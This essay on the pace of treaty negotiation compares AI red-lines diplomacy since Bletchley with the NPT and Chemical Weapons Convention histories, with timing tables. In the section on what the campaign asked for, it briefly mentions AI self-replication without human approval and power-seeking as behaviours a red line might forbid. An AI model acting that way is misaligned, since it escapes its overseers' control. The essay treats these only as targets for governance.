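# How long treaties take to negotiate, and what that says about AI diplomacy three years after Bletchley

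## The question, and how to time a treaty

In November 2023, governments met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). More summits followed, and the United Nations opened discussions too. By early December 2026, three years later, states had concluded no binding international agreement that sets limits AI may never cross. Some observers consider this a failure, while others think diplomacy usually moves at about this pace. Much of the disagreement depends on how one measures the time treaties take.

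The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a civil society campaign launched on 22 September 2025 during the UN General Assembly, urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. That gave them a little over fifteen months. The campaign's organisers were the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. According to its press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), the journalist and Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the call at the UN, and more than 200 prominent people had signed it, including ten Nobel laureates.

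In late November 2026, with less than six weeks of that time left, UN Secretary-General António Guterres closed a summit on AI safety in Barbados by asking states to "begin discussions" on a shared framework for managing AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that he wants the framework within a year, but beginning discussions is still some way short of drafting it.

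Those who see a dead end attribute it to what governments want. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht argues that agreement before the most powerful systems arrive is nearly impossible, for three reasons. The United States needs little from other countries on AI regulation, so it has no reason to make concessions. Checking compliance would mean opening closely guarded models to outsiders. And governments keep changing their view of AI, treating it as a consumer issue one year and a security issue the next, so an early agreement would not last. Leicht expects narrow deals in reaction to a crisis, if any. *Breaking the deadlock* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, similarly argues that better-designed summits cannot resolve the conflict of interests among the main players, though a crisis might create a limited opportunity for agreement.

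The case for patience is that three years is short compared with the time other treaties have taken. Bennett (2025), in *Evolution of Treaties*, interviewed 21 negotiators, diplomats and other experts, reviewed ten arms control treaties, and concluded that most such treaties are "decades in the making". On climate change, governments needed 21 years of conferences to reach the Paris Agreement. Tech Policy Press' *After Paris* treats that precedent as a warning to the AI summits, not as an excuse for them.

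If AI diplomacy is merely young, more time should bring progress, but if rival interests are blocking it, another five years of summits may not. The total number of years can't show which reading is right, because a long negotiation may be either advancing or stalled. It helps to know how the time was spent, which requires dividing treaty-making into stages.

### What the campaign asked for

In this debate, a red line is a limit on what AI systems may do, or on what people may use them for, that states intend nobody ever to cross. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, distinguishes the two kinds. A ban on using AI for mass surveillance restricts the people who deploy a system, even though the system itself may be capable of it. A ban on self-replication, in which an AI system copies or improves itself without human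 approval, restricts the system's behaviour, and developers would have to build the system so that it cannot do this even when instructed to.

Behavioural limits are harder to write into a treaty because negotiators need definitions precise enough to test. Self-replication involves identifiable actions, but nobody has a comparably clear test for whether an AI system is "power-seeking". The OECD post also calls for proof of compliance before deployment, but acknowledges that developers of current language models probably cannot provide it. The Global Call endorses no particular list of red lines and leaves scientists and diplomats to define them.

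A binding agreement, unlike a declaration or a pledge, creates obligations under international law. Red lines and binding agreements can exist without each other. In 2024 the leaders of the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons, which is a red line without a treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation whose conventions are open to outside states, has produced a treaty on AI without the sort of red lines the campaign wants. It is a framework convention, which sets principles and institutions first and leaves specific limits to later protocols. Negotiations began in spring 2022 and took roughly two years, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026). Javadi's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* dates the treaty's adoption to 17 May 2024 and notes that it exempts AI systems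 for national security. Governments can therefore write binding law on AI fairly quickly, at least when they leave out the most contentious uses.

The Global Call's documents differ on what it wanted by the end of 2026. The English text asks for an "international agreement" that is operational and has "robust enforcement mechanisms", but it doesn't use the words "binding" or "treaty". The French version, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, asks for a political agreement ("accord politique international"), while the press release warns of the dangers of a world without binding rules. The FAQ suggests a much more modest goal for the end of 2026: either a General Assembly resolution that invites negotiations or a joint statement in which a group of willing states launches them, with a treaty to come afterwards.

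So the deadline can mean enforceable limits, a political deal, or the start of a negotiation. Anyone who calls December 2026 a failure because no treaty exists is applying a stricter test than the campaign's own list of next steps. But governments do not seem close to meeting even the more lenient test, since Guterres would hardly have needed to ask them to begin discussions if they had been about to launch negotiations.

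### From warning to entry into force

Treaties of this kind usually start with a warning. Scientists report a danger, or a weapon injures so many people that the public takes notice. Diplomacy begins later, when a government puts a formal proposal to others or when governments first meet on the issue. If enough of them agree to go further, they adopt a negotiating mandate, a formal decision to start drafting a binding text. A UN General Assembly resolution can serve as this mandate.

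Delegates then draft and bargain until they adopt a final text. Adoption fixes the wording but does not make any state a party. Governments sign the treaty to show that they intend to join, then accept its obligations by ratifying it, often after a vote in parliament. The treaty enters into force, and starts to bind its parties, once it meets a condition in its text, commonly a set number of ratifications.

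The chapters that follow divide this sequence into three stages:

- The **agenda stage** runs from the first formal proposal or meeting between governments on an issue to the negotiating mandate.
- The **negotiation stage** runs from the mandate to the adoption of a final text.
- The **ratification stage** runs from adoption to entry into force. Signature falls within it.

None of the three includes the years of warnings before any government acts. This omission matters, because a slow response to scientists is also a delay. But we can only guess when a worry became a warning, whereas governments leave dated records of proposals and meetings.

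Treaty-making has been less orderly than this scheme suggests. Bennett describes arms control as a series of ongoing conversations, in which one treaty prepares the ground for another, and the negotiation phase as highly dynamic and non-linear. He found that in most cases states had worked on technical definitions or verification methods for years, sometimes decades, before official negotiations began. A short negotiation stage may therefore come after most of the work is done. Someone who counts only that stage will wrongly conclude that diplomats can produce a treaty from nothing in a couple of years.

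### Where the clock starts and stops

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, shows how much the starting date matters. The text took about ten years if we count from Ireland's first proposal at the UN in 1958 to its completion in 1968, but under three years if we count from November 1965, when the General Assembly gave the negotiating mandate. The treaty entered into force nearly two years after the text was finished, in 1970.

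The closest match for the three years since Bletchley is the roughly seven years between Ireland's proposal and the negotiating mandate, because AI red lines have no such mandate. By that measure, AI diplomacy is somewhere in the middle of a comparable agenda stage, assuming it ever reaches the end of one. Three years look early against the full ten that followed Ireland's proposal, but those ten include the negotiation as well as the agenda stage. They look late against the negotiation alone, which took under three years, but negotiation on AI red lines has not begun.

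The same ambiguity explains how two accounts of treaty history can report very different speeds. *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda from the French Center for AI Safety, mentions fast agreements that went "from credible threat to global treaty in under 2.5 years" and names time pressure as something they had in common. Bennett's treaties took decades. These claims can both be true, because Bennett counts the preparatory work and the research agenda counts only from the credible threat. But counting from that point makes the process look faster than it was, because people tend to decide in hindsight that a threat became credible when governments began to hurry, which leaves out the slow years before.

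End dates can also be inconsistent. The FAQ of the Global Call for AI Red Lines lists past treaties, each with a year, to show that agreement is possible. It dates the Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) by their entry into force, but the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) and the landmine treaty (1997) by the adoption of their texts, and both took effect later. This doesn't affect the FAQ's argument, but durations computed from its list would not be comparable.

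### Comparing AI with past cases

Calling a pace normal means comparing it with other cases. A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in a group of comparable past cases. If eight out of ten similar treaties had spent more than three years in the agenda stage, the base rate for taking that long would be 80 per cent, and three years without a mandate would be unremarkable. The comparison group is called the reference class, and there is no neutral way to choose it.

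*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) analyses 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021. It covers oversight rather than speed, but its results show how narrowing the set of agreements can change the conclusion. Nearly 40 per cent of the agreements have no oversight mechanism. Since the Global Call advocates robust enforcement, one might reasonably count only agreements under which an independent body verifies compliance. States concluded 17 of those in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. An analyst using the whole set would conclude that states make arms control agreements fairly regularly, but might conclude from the verified agreements alone that states have nearly stopped making them.

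Specialists also disagree about what AI resembles. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Leicht thinks AI agreements would be closer to disarmament treaties than to the harmonisation of civilian technology, because any check on compliance would involve secrets that states consider vital to their security. Wan and colleagues see autonomous weapons as more like biological weapons, because developers can build autonomous weapons on civilian hardware and a model made for logistics can be adapted for targeting.

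A third difficulty is that some talks have not yet produced a treaty and may never do so, which means that only their minimum duration is known. The talks on autonomous weapons, which began in 2013, are one example. On 24 November 2026 Guterres repeated his call for states to launch negotiations on a binding instrument, as reported in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Leaving out unfinished cases would make treaties look faster to negotiate than they are, since the slowest processes are the most likely to be unfinished.

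The next chapters time four treaties, on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons, ozone and landmines. People who argue about AI often cite them, and all four appear in the Global Call's FAQ. Each is relevant to a different doubt about an AI treaty. Cold War rivals negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty while distrusting each other at least as much as Washington and Beijing do now. The Chemical Weapons Convention created an inspection body that has overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, over 72,000 tonnes in all. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments phased out substances that industry was selling at a profit. The landmine treaty went ahead without the largest military powers.

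All four treaties also succeeded, at least in the sense that states finished them and brought them into force. They can therefore show how long success took, but not how often such attempts succeed. That is one reason to time the two unfinished AI processes alongside them.

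## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1958 to 1970

In 1958 only the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom had nuclear weapons. On 17 October that year, Ireland proposed the first UN resolution against the "further dissemination" of these weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*. The resulting treaty took effect on 5 March 1970, almost eleven and a half years later. Under it, the nuclear states promise not to transfer their weapons to anyone, and the other members agree not to acquire any. In return, those other members keep their right to civilian nuclear technology and get a promise of negotiations on disarmament.

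### Ireland's resolutions

The online course Nuclear Policy 101 (2021) explains that experts in the late 1950s mostly feared that the United States would transfer nuclear weapons to West Germany and other members of NATO, the Western military alliance, and hardly worried about trade in nuclear materials and equipment. NATO leaders had agreed in December 1957 to keep stocks of American warheads in Europe. American personnel guarded the warheads, and allied forces would receive them only if the US president released them in a war.

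Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, did not press his 1958 draft to a vote. A year later the General Assembly adopted an Irish text suggesting that disarmament negotiators consider whether an international agreement was feasible. Aiken needed American support to overcome other NATO governments' reservations, and according to the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor* he got it only after John F. Kennedy became president in 1961. On 4 December 1961 the Assembly unanimously adopted Ireland's resolution 1665, calling for an agreement under which nuclear states would keep control of their weapons and other states would neither make nor receive any.

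This resolution was arguably the negotiating mandate, but little drafting followed. Negotiations moved to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, a new forum that began work in Geneva in 1962 with the United States and the Soviet Union as co-chairs. France had a seat but stayed away. The committee was meant to cover all kinds of disarmament. Its work plan started with a ban on nuclear tests and a halt to the production of bomb material, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). By the spring of 1964, negotiators had secured a partial test ban and shelved the production halt, so fewer issues competed with non-proliferation for their attention.

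### The dispute over sharing weapons within NATO

The main obstacle was an American plan for a Multilateral Force (MLF), a fleet of NATO ships with American nuclear missiles and mixed-nationality crews. *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017) traces the plan to December 1960. US officials saw the MLF as a way to prevent proliferation, because they thought West Germany would be less likely to build its own bomb if it had a share in a common force. Soviet leaders saw it as a step towards a German bomb.

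In April 1963 the Americans showed the Soviets a three-article draft treaty, along with a note that kept the MLF possible. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, did not object to NATO's existing arrangements, but he rejected any multilateral force. He predicted that West Germany would try to replace unanimous decisions with majority votes, which would remove the American veto over firing the weapons. That autumn the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told Kennedy that Moscow would sign a treaty if Washington dropped the MLF. The two governments struck roughly this bargain three years later.

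Meanwhile, both had allies to satisfy. Poland and East Germany urged Moscow to hold out, while West Germany wanted a say in how NATO would use nuclear weapons. In October 1964 the Soviet leadership removed Nikita Khrushchev, who had been fairly accommodating on the issue. That December President Lyndon Johnson told his officials to stop pressing allies to accept the MLF, but its supporters in the State Department carried on. US diplomats described the Soviet response to the American bombing of North Vietnam in 1965 as a "freeze" in relations. According to the State Department's official history, though, Moscow made exceptions where it saw a strong national interest, and by late 1966 the two sides were making modest progress on non-proliferation.

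China tested its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964, two days after Khrushchev's fall. The test alarmed Washington, and three months later the government's *Gilpatrick Committee Report* (1965) recommended formal multilateral agreements. The test also made Soviet leaders realise that they might soon have several nuclear-armed neighbours. Leicht and Chatham House think a crisis could make an AI agreement possible. China's test gives that view some support, because it gave the superpowers a stronger reason to agree. But the mandate came thirteen months after the test, and the superpowers, still divided over the MLF, needed almost two years to settle their main dispute.

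### The 1965 mandate and the bargain of 1966

The United States submitted a full draft treaty in Geneva on 17 August 1965, and the Soviet Union answered with its own on 24 September. The American draft banned transfers of nuclear weapons into the "national control" of a non-nuclear state, which did not rule out a jointly run force. The Soviet draft denied non-nuclear states any right to participate in the ownership, control or use of nuclear weapons. Some American officials feared that this would outlaw NATO's existing arrangements as well.

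In the General Assembly that autumn, each superpower proposed a resolution that suited its own position. Delegates instead chose a text from the eight non-aligned members of the Geneva committee, and the Assembly adopted it as resolution 2028 on 19 November 1965, by 93 votes to none with five abstentions. The Assembly wanted a treaty without loopholes, with workable provisions and an acceptable balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

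The mandate did not settle the dispute over NATO. In December the US secretary of state, Dean Rusk, quoted the passage about loopholes to argue for a quick agreement. A month later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, quoted the same passage when he challenged Johnson about NATO's plans.

The talks moved once Washington could offer West Germany an alternative to a shared nuclear force. In mid-1965 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara proposed a NATO committee in which allies could help plan for nuclear war without owning or controlling any weapons. By June 1966 Dobrynin was telling American officials that this kind of consultation did not concern Moscow. In September the West German chancellor, Ludwig Erhard, told Johnson that nobody expected a shared force any longer. That month Rusk and Gromyko met in New York, where their negotiators found the basis for a common text. The two sides agreed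 on the wording about transfers early in 1967.

The PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I and II of the NPT* (2025) puts the stall at almost three years, though 41 months passed between Dobrynin's rejection in April 1963 and the New York meetings. Gromyko complained to Rusk that "we have wasted a lot of time", according to a Soviet record in the University of Maryland Digital Archive. He gave the example of India, whose foreign minister a year earlier had been only cautiously exploring whether to attach conditions for the nuclear powers. The delay had given other governments time to raise their demands.

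### What the non-nuclear states changed

On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted separate but identical drafts. They had left the article on inspection blank, and several other members of the committee wanted changes, as the United Nations' *Disarmament and Related Matters* records. Mexico asked the two powers to move the nuclear states' promises on disarmament from the preamble into the treaty's operative articles. Burr (2018), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, attributes the pressure for changes to non-nuclear states' fear of permanent "second class status". The result was Article VI, which commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but does not oblige them to reach an agreement. Romania wanted specific measures, such as an end to the manufacture of nuclear weapons, but failed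 to get them.

America's allies had more leverage because Washington feared they might refuse to sign. West Germany and Italy did not want to renounce nuclear weapons forever. They won a review conference after five years, with the option of more, and another conference after 25 years to decide whether the treaty should continue.

Brazil wanted the right to develop nuclear explosives for civil engineering. Negotiators refused, because such a device could serve as a weapon, but they allowed the nuclear powers to supply peaceful explosions as a service. Several non-aligned states also sought legally binding guarantees against nuclear attack. The United States would not accept these in the treaty, partly because NATO planned to use nuclear weapons first in a European war if necessary. The UN Security Council passed a separate resolution on 19 June 1968 instead. India cited the lack of guarantees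 as one reason for refusing to sign the treaty.

The co-chairs presented a joint text on 11 March 1968. The General Assembly's disarmament committee debated it for nearly five weeks, and more than seventy delegations spoke, according to the United Nations record. After further amendments, the Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July.

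### Inspection came late

The U.S. Department of State's 1964 *Draft Position Paper* recommended international safeguards, meaning checks that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons, but allowed for a treaty without them if Moscow objected. In 1965 Dobrynin suggested that the superpowers' intelligence agencies could do the checking. Rusk replied that it was too soon to rely on good faith alone.

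By 1967 negotiators agreed that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded ten years earlier, should carry out the treaty's inspections. They still disagreed about Euratom, the European Community's nuclear organisation, which ran its own inspections. The Soviet Union called this self-policing. America's non-nuclear allies wanted inspectors to interfere as little as possible, and worried that the nuclear powers would gain a commercial advantage because the treaty would exempt them from inspection. The parties settled the matter in early 1968 by letting Euratom make an agreement with the IAEA on how the agency's safeguards would apply to Euratom's members.

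Even then, they left the details of inspection to the IAEA's board. The board agreed on a model safeguards agreement in April 1971, 34 months after the General Assembly endorsed the treaty and 13 months after the treaty took effect. Under it, each non-nuclear state declares its nuclear material and inspectors check the accounts. Inspectors concentrated on declared material and known facilities. In 1991 they discovered the full extent of a secret Iraqi programme that the system had missed. The board approved a stronger but voluntary protocol in May 1997.

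Three non-nuclear parties, Equatorial Guinea, Guinea and Somalia, still lacked a comprehensive safeguards agreement in April 2026, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The treaty's entry into force in 1970 therefore shows when states accepted the ban, but not when inspectors could check compliance with it. The IAEA already had inspectors and several years of experience, which made postponing the details less risky.

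### A decade or under three years?

| Stage | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | 17 October 1958: Ireland's first proposal | 19 November 1965: resolution 2028 | 85 months |
| Negotiation | 19 November 1965 | 12 June 1968: General Assembly endorses the text | 31 months |
| Ratification | 12 June 1968 | 5 March 1970: entry into force | 21 months |

In *European perspectives on the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, Doyle uses the ten-year count of 116 months. A post on New Paradigms Forum is closer to the short count because it dates the start of the Geneva committee's work on the treaty to 1965.

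The short count leaves out much of the work, as Bennett found for most arms control treaties. By the time the Assembly gave the mandate, both superpowers had written full drafts and had known each other's main conditions for two years. The long count overstates the drafting time, since governments did not spend ten years drafting. Once they found a way around the MLF in September 1966, they needed only 21 months to settle the argument over inspection and finish the text.

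The boundary between the first two stages is also debatable. If resolution 1665 counts as the mandate, the agenda stage shrinks to 38 months and the negotiation stage grows to 78. Resolution 2028 is the better choice because it set out what the treaty should contain and serious negotiation followed. The time from the first proposal to the finished text is the same either way, and "a decade" describes it fairly.

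Ratification was fairly quick, partly because the negotiators had set a low threshold for the treaty to take effect. The United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and 40 other states had to ratify it, but France, China and the countries that seemed most likely to build a bomb next did not. When it took effect with 46 parties, West Germany and Japan, two of the states that had worried the superpowers most, had not yet joined. Both had done so by 1977.

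### Nuclear weapons spread during the talks

Between Ireland's first proposal and the final text, the number of nuclear-armed states rose from three to five, as France tested its first nuclear weapon in 1960 and China in 1964. The count is six if it includes Israel, which, according to the Arms Control Association, secretly acquired the ability to build a nuclear device around 1967.

The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967. France and China therefore qualified, although neither had taken part in the negotiations. An earlier treaty would probably not have stopped them, because both regarded the talks as an attempt to take away their new status. But the delay meant that the treaty recognised five nuclear powers instead of the three that existed at the start.

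Nuclear weapons still spread much more slowly than Kennedy had feared in March 1963, when he warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine countries are known to have them today. It is hard to say how much of the difference is due to the treaty, since American security guarantees also gave allies a reason not to build their own.

France said in 1968 that it would behave as though it had joined the treaty, while China rejected the treaty as discriminatory. Both acceded in 1992, China on 9 March and France on 3 August, 22 years after the treaty took effect.

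## The Chemical Weapons Convention, 1968 to 1997

On 15 August 1968, six weeks after the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, the same Geneva committee put chemical weapons on its agenda. The resulting treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, was ready in September 1992 and took effect on 29 April 1997. This is the slowest of the four cases, but it produced by far the most demanding inspections.

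### A ban on use but not on possession

Gas caused more than a million casualties in the First World War, around 100,000 of them fatal. In 1925 governments responded with the Geneva Protocol, which prohibits using chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but not developing, producing or storing them. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer 1990) recounts that the United States had first proposed a ban on exports, but many states complained that this would favour countries that already had the weapons or could make them. Too many countries also opposed a ban on production.

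About forty states joined the Protocol with reservations that let them retaliate in kind, which made it little more than a promise not to use gas first. The Protocol had no inspections or penalties. The superpowers built up large arsenals during the Cold War. Kenyon's *Chemical Weapons in the Twentieth Century* puts them at 40,000 tonnes of chemical agent for the Soviet Union and 29,000 for the United States when the Cold War ended.

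The UN took up chemical weapons again in 1966 because American forces were using herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam. In 1968, Sweden got chemical and biological weapons onto the Geneva agenda, according to *Genesis and Historical Development*, a history from NACWC, India's national authority for the convention.

### Biological weapons go first

Britain proposed in 1968 to negotiate on biological weapons separately from chemical ones. Western governments argued that germs were too unpredictable to be of much use in battle, so a state that cheated would gain little and a treaty would not need strict inspections. Chemical weapons had repeatedly proved useful in battle, and a hidden stockpile might matter in a war. The Soviet bloc and many non-aligned states wanted a single treaty because they feared that a chemical weapons ban would otherwise never follow. The Soviet bloc accepted a separate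 biological treaty in March 1971, after the United States had unilaterally renounced biological weapons.

Negotiators then quickly finished the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system. Its parties promised to continue negotiating in good faith on chemical weapons. Bernauer doubts that verification was the only reason for the split. Armed forces saw some value in chemical weapons and did not want to give them up, and demanding strict inspections was a respectable way to put off the question.

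For the rest of the decade, delegates exchanged papers, about sixty between 1972 and 1978, without a formal negotiating group. The Soviet bloc's 1972 draft copied the biological weapons treaty and relied on states to police themselves. In 1974, Japan suggested first banning the chemicals that states could verify and adding others as methods improved. A British draft of 1976 included on-site inspections. Kenyon regards the disagreement over inspections as the main obstacle in these years, because the Soviet bloc rejected them entirely and the West insisted on them.

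The United States and the Soviet Union also negotiated privately from 1976 to 1980. They agreed that the ban should be comprehensive, and that states should declare their chemical weapons and destroy them within ten years. They also agreed on controls on precursors, the ingredients of chemical agents, and on an international committee with a technical secretariat. The Soviet Union even accepted the possibility of inspections on request, so long as the state receiving the request could refuse. The talks ended in July 1980 as relations between the two countries deteriorated. By then the two sides had settled many of the provisions in the final treaty, which was completed twelve years later.

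The Geneva conference set up a working group on chemical weapons on 17 March 1980. The group sorted the issues into the scope of the ban, verification and "other matters", but it did not get a mandate to negotiate a text until 1984.

### Why inspection was so difficult

Declared stockpiles were the easiest to verify, because inspectors would know where to go and could watch the destruction. The Soviet Union accepted this in principle in 1982, and in 1984 it agreed to have inspectors continuously present at destruction sites. But it wanted to keep the locations of its stocks secret until just before it destroyed them, while Western states wanted them disclosed within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force.

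Civilian industry was a harder problem. German chemists discovered nerve agents while researching pesticides, and many of the ingredients still have both uses. A plant that makes them for weapons may look much like any other chemical plant, so analysts cannot use satellite images to tell the two apart. The Soviet bloc proposed to ban commercial production of methyl-phosphorus compounds, from which several nerve agents are made. Western governments thought this would interfere too much with legitimate business. But if the chemicals remained legal, somebody would have to check what companies did with them.

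Companies worried that inspectors would take their trade secrets. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members accounted for about 90 per cent of American production, endorsed the treaty in October 1987, but it wanted confidential information protected and warned that no routine system could be foolproof. The United States held a trial inspection at a private plant in February 1989, and other countries ran similar trials. That September, at a conference in Canberra, representatives of the world's chemical industry jointly backed a ban for the first time. Leicht's objection to inspecting AI models therefore has a precedent, though in this case the firms came to support the ban. Bernauer notes that they had taken little interest until a treaty suddenly seemed within reach, around 1986 or 1987. Much of the practical work on industrial inspection therefore had to wait until the negotiations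 had progressed.

The most contentious problem was how to find weapons at undeclared sites. Under the American draft of 1984, any party could request an inspection of another's government facilities at 48 hours' notice, and the other could not refuse. Smithson's *Still Rudderless* says the proposal shocked other governments, because until then states had monitored arms control agreements only with their own satellites and intelligence. American and Soviet inspectors had not yet carried out even a routine visit.

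The draft also let private owners turn inspectors away, because the US Constitution protects private property against unreasonable searches. This looked one-sided to countries where the state owned most of the chemical industry. In 1986 the United States extended mandatory inspections to private firms that supplied the government, but the Soviet Union wanted them to cover all private plants, including those of American companies abroad. India, Brazil, China and a few others worried instead that states would request inspections to spy on a rival or embarrass it.

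### Gas in the Iran–Iraq war

In March 1984 the UN Secretary-General reported that investigators had confirmed the use of mustard gas and nerve agent against Iranian troops. George Bush, then US vice-president, presented the American draft in Geneva a month later. Kenyon credits the gas attacks with creating a new sense of urgency. They were not the only cause, since Bush had already set out US demands on inspection in February 1983.

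The conference's new mandate, also from 1984, covered everything about the treaty "except for its final drafting". Most delegations later wanted to delete the exception, but the United States refused, and the conference's consensus rule let any participating state block a decision. Still, delegates now had a "rolling text", a shared draft based largely on the American proposal, with disputed wording in brackets. It recorded what they had agreed, so they did not have to start again each year.

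Iraq's gas attacks made a chemical weapons treaty more urgent, but they were not enough to produce one. Iraq went on using gas until 1988, including against Kurdish civilians at Halabja, and UN teams repeatedly confirmed the attacks. The Security Council passed resolutions condemning chemical weapons only in the last months of the war with Iran. Bernauer describes progress in the Geneva negotiations in 1984 and 1985 as modest, because East and West still disagreed about inspection. The attacks had not made the Soviet Union any readier to admit inspectors.

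### The Soviet shift of 1987

That changed under Mikhail Gorbachev. In January 1986 he offered to declare Soviet production plants promptly once a treaty was in force. In March 1987 the Soviet Union first acknowledged that it had chemical weapons, and in April it announced that it had stopped making them. On 6 August its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the conference that the Soviet Union would accept inspections at short notice with no right of refusal.

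Britain had proposed a compromise that would have let a state under suspicion offer alternatives to full access, such as samples taken around the facility. This prepared the way for the Soviet Union to go further and accept the stricter American version. Bernauer attributes the change mainly to internal developments in the Soviet bloc. Shevardnadze conceded in 1989 that on stopping production and accepting other limits, "yes, we did wait too long".

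As an immediate result, delegates largely settled during 1987 how inspectors would verify the destruction of weapons, and all but France officially agreed that states would have to disclose at the start where their stocks were. In December the superpowers signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Smithson identifies as the first disarmament agreement with routine inspections. Their experience with it helped them work out joint procedures in 1989 for short-notice visits.

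### The last reserves, 1987 to 1992

Once negotiators had accepted the principle of inspection, other disputes became more prominent. France proposed in 1987 that every party be allowed a "security stockpile" of 1,000 to 2,000 tonnes while the larger arsenals shrank. Nearly all other delegations objected, and President François Mitterrand withdrew the idea the next year. At a conference of 149 states in Paris in January 1989, some Arab governments refused to give up chemical weapons as long as Israel kept nuclear ones.

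By then the United States had become an obstacle as well. In December 1987 it had begun final assembly of binary shells, in which two less dangerous ingredients mix in flight to form a nerve agent. Two years later Bush, now president, offered to destroy 98 per cent of American stocks within eight years of the treaty taking effect, but wanted to keep the rest until every state able to make chemical weapons had joined. His officials also considered continuing production under the treaty. In June 1990 Bush and Gorbachev agreed that both countries would stop production and cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each by 2002.

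The United States gave up its reserve after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq's chemical weapons had threatened American troops. On 13 May, Bush promised to destroy all American stocks within ten years of the treaty's entry into force, regardless of which other countries joined (George H. W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991). He also renounced chemical retaliation and called for a target date to finish the talks. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *International Chemical-Arms Ban Draws Closer*, his earlier position had been extremely unpopular in Geneva, where only the Soviets supported it.

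The United States also softened its position on inspection, and in July it submitted a new proposal with Australia, Britain and Japan. *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper against ratification from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, complains that these concessions put the talks "on the fast track". But the retreat on inspection was only partial, since the final text still bars states from refusing a short-notice inspection.

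The UN General Assembly urged the conference in December 1991 to finish within a year. The rolling text was at least 220 pages long and still contained many brackets. On 19 March 1992 Australia submitted a complete draft with a compromise for every open issue. McCormack, in *Some Australian Efforts to Promote Chemical Weapons Non-Proliferation and Disarmament*, is certain that the talks would not have ended that year without the draft, though he wrote the article to highlight Australia's contribution. The committee's German chairman, Adolf Ritter von Wagner, drew on the draft for his own text in June and revised it in August to satisfy the remaining objectors. The conference adopted the convention on 3 September.

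The treaty opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993, and 130 states signed within days. *The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention* (Robinson and Meselson, 1993) explains that the treaty would take effect 180 days after the 65th ratification. That happened on 29 April 1997, which puts the 65th ratification at the end of October 1996, nearly four years after the signing ceremony. According to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists, the US government sent the treaty to the Senate in November 1993 but did not ratify it until 25 April 1997, four days before it took effect.

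### Writing for chemicals nobody had invented

The negotiators defined chemical weapons by purpose, because a treaty that banned only a list of known poisons would have been out of date as soon as somebody invented a new one. Under the convention, any toxic chemical or precursor is a chemical weapon unless it is meant for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against gas. Police may use tear gas to control a riot, for instance, but an army may not use it as a method of warfare.

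*The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), a fact sheet from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), points out two advantages of this rule. A newly discovered agent with no peaceful use is illegal from the start, and inspectors may visit the laboratory or factory that made it. The rule also spares states from having to decide whether a chemical with both civilian and military uses is dangerous in itself. The negotiators started from the wording of the Biological Weapons Convention, which already banned agents in types and quantities with no peaceful justification.

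But a purpose is hard to inspect, and officials who decide which plants to visit need names and quantities, so the convention also has lists of chemicals, called schedules. Sweden suggested in 1985 that states sort chemicals by risk and apply different rules to each group. In the final version, Schedule 1 covers warfare agents and precursors with few peaceful uses, and it carries the tightest controls. Schedule 2 covers important precursors with more commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in large quantities but that have also been used in weapons.

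Delegates moved the lists into an annex in 1989, together with rules for revising them, so that states could update the lists as chemistry changed without changing the ban. The lists determine how closely inspectors watch a chemical, not whether using it as a weapon is legal, so a new agent is banned at once but may receive less routine scrutiny until states add it. Delegates had considered a further list for highly toxic chemicals that nobody had yet turned into weapons, but could not agree on one.

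### Verification or politics?

| Stage | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | 15 August 1968: Geneva agenda item | 1984: mandate to negotiate a text | about 188 months |
| Negotiation | 1984 | 3 September 1992: adoption | about 101 months |
| Ratification | 3 September 1992 | 29 April 1997: entry into force | 56 months |

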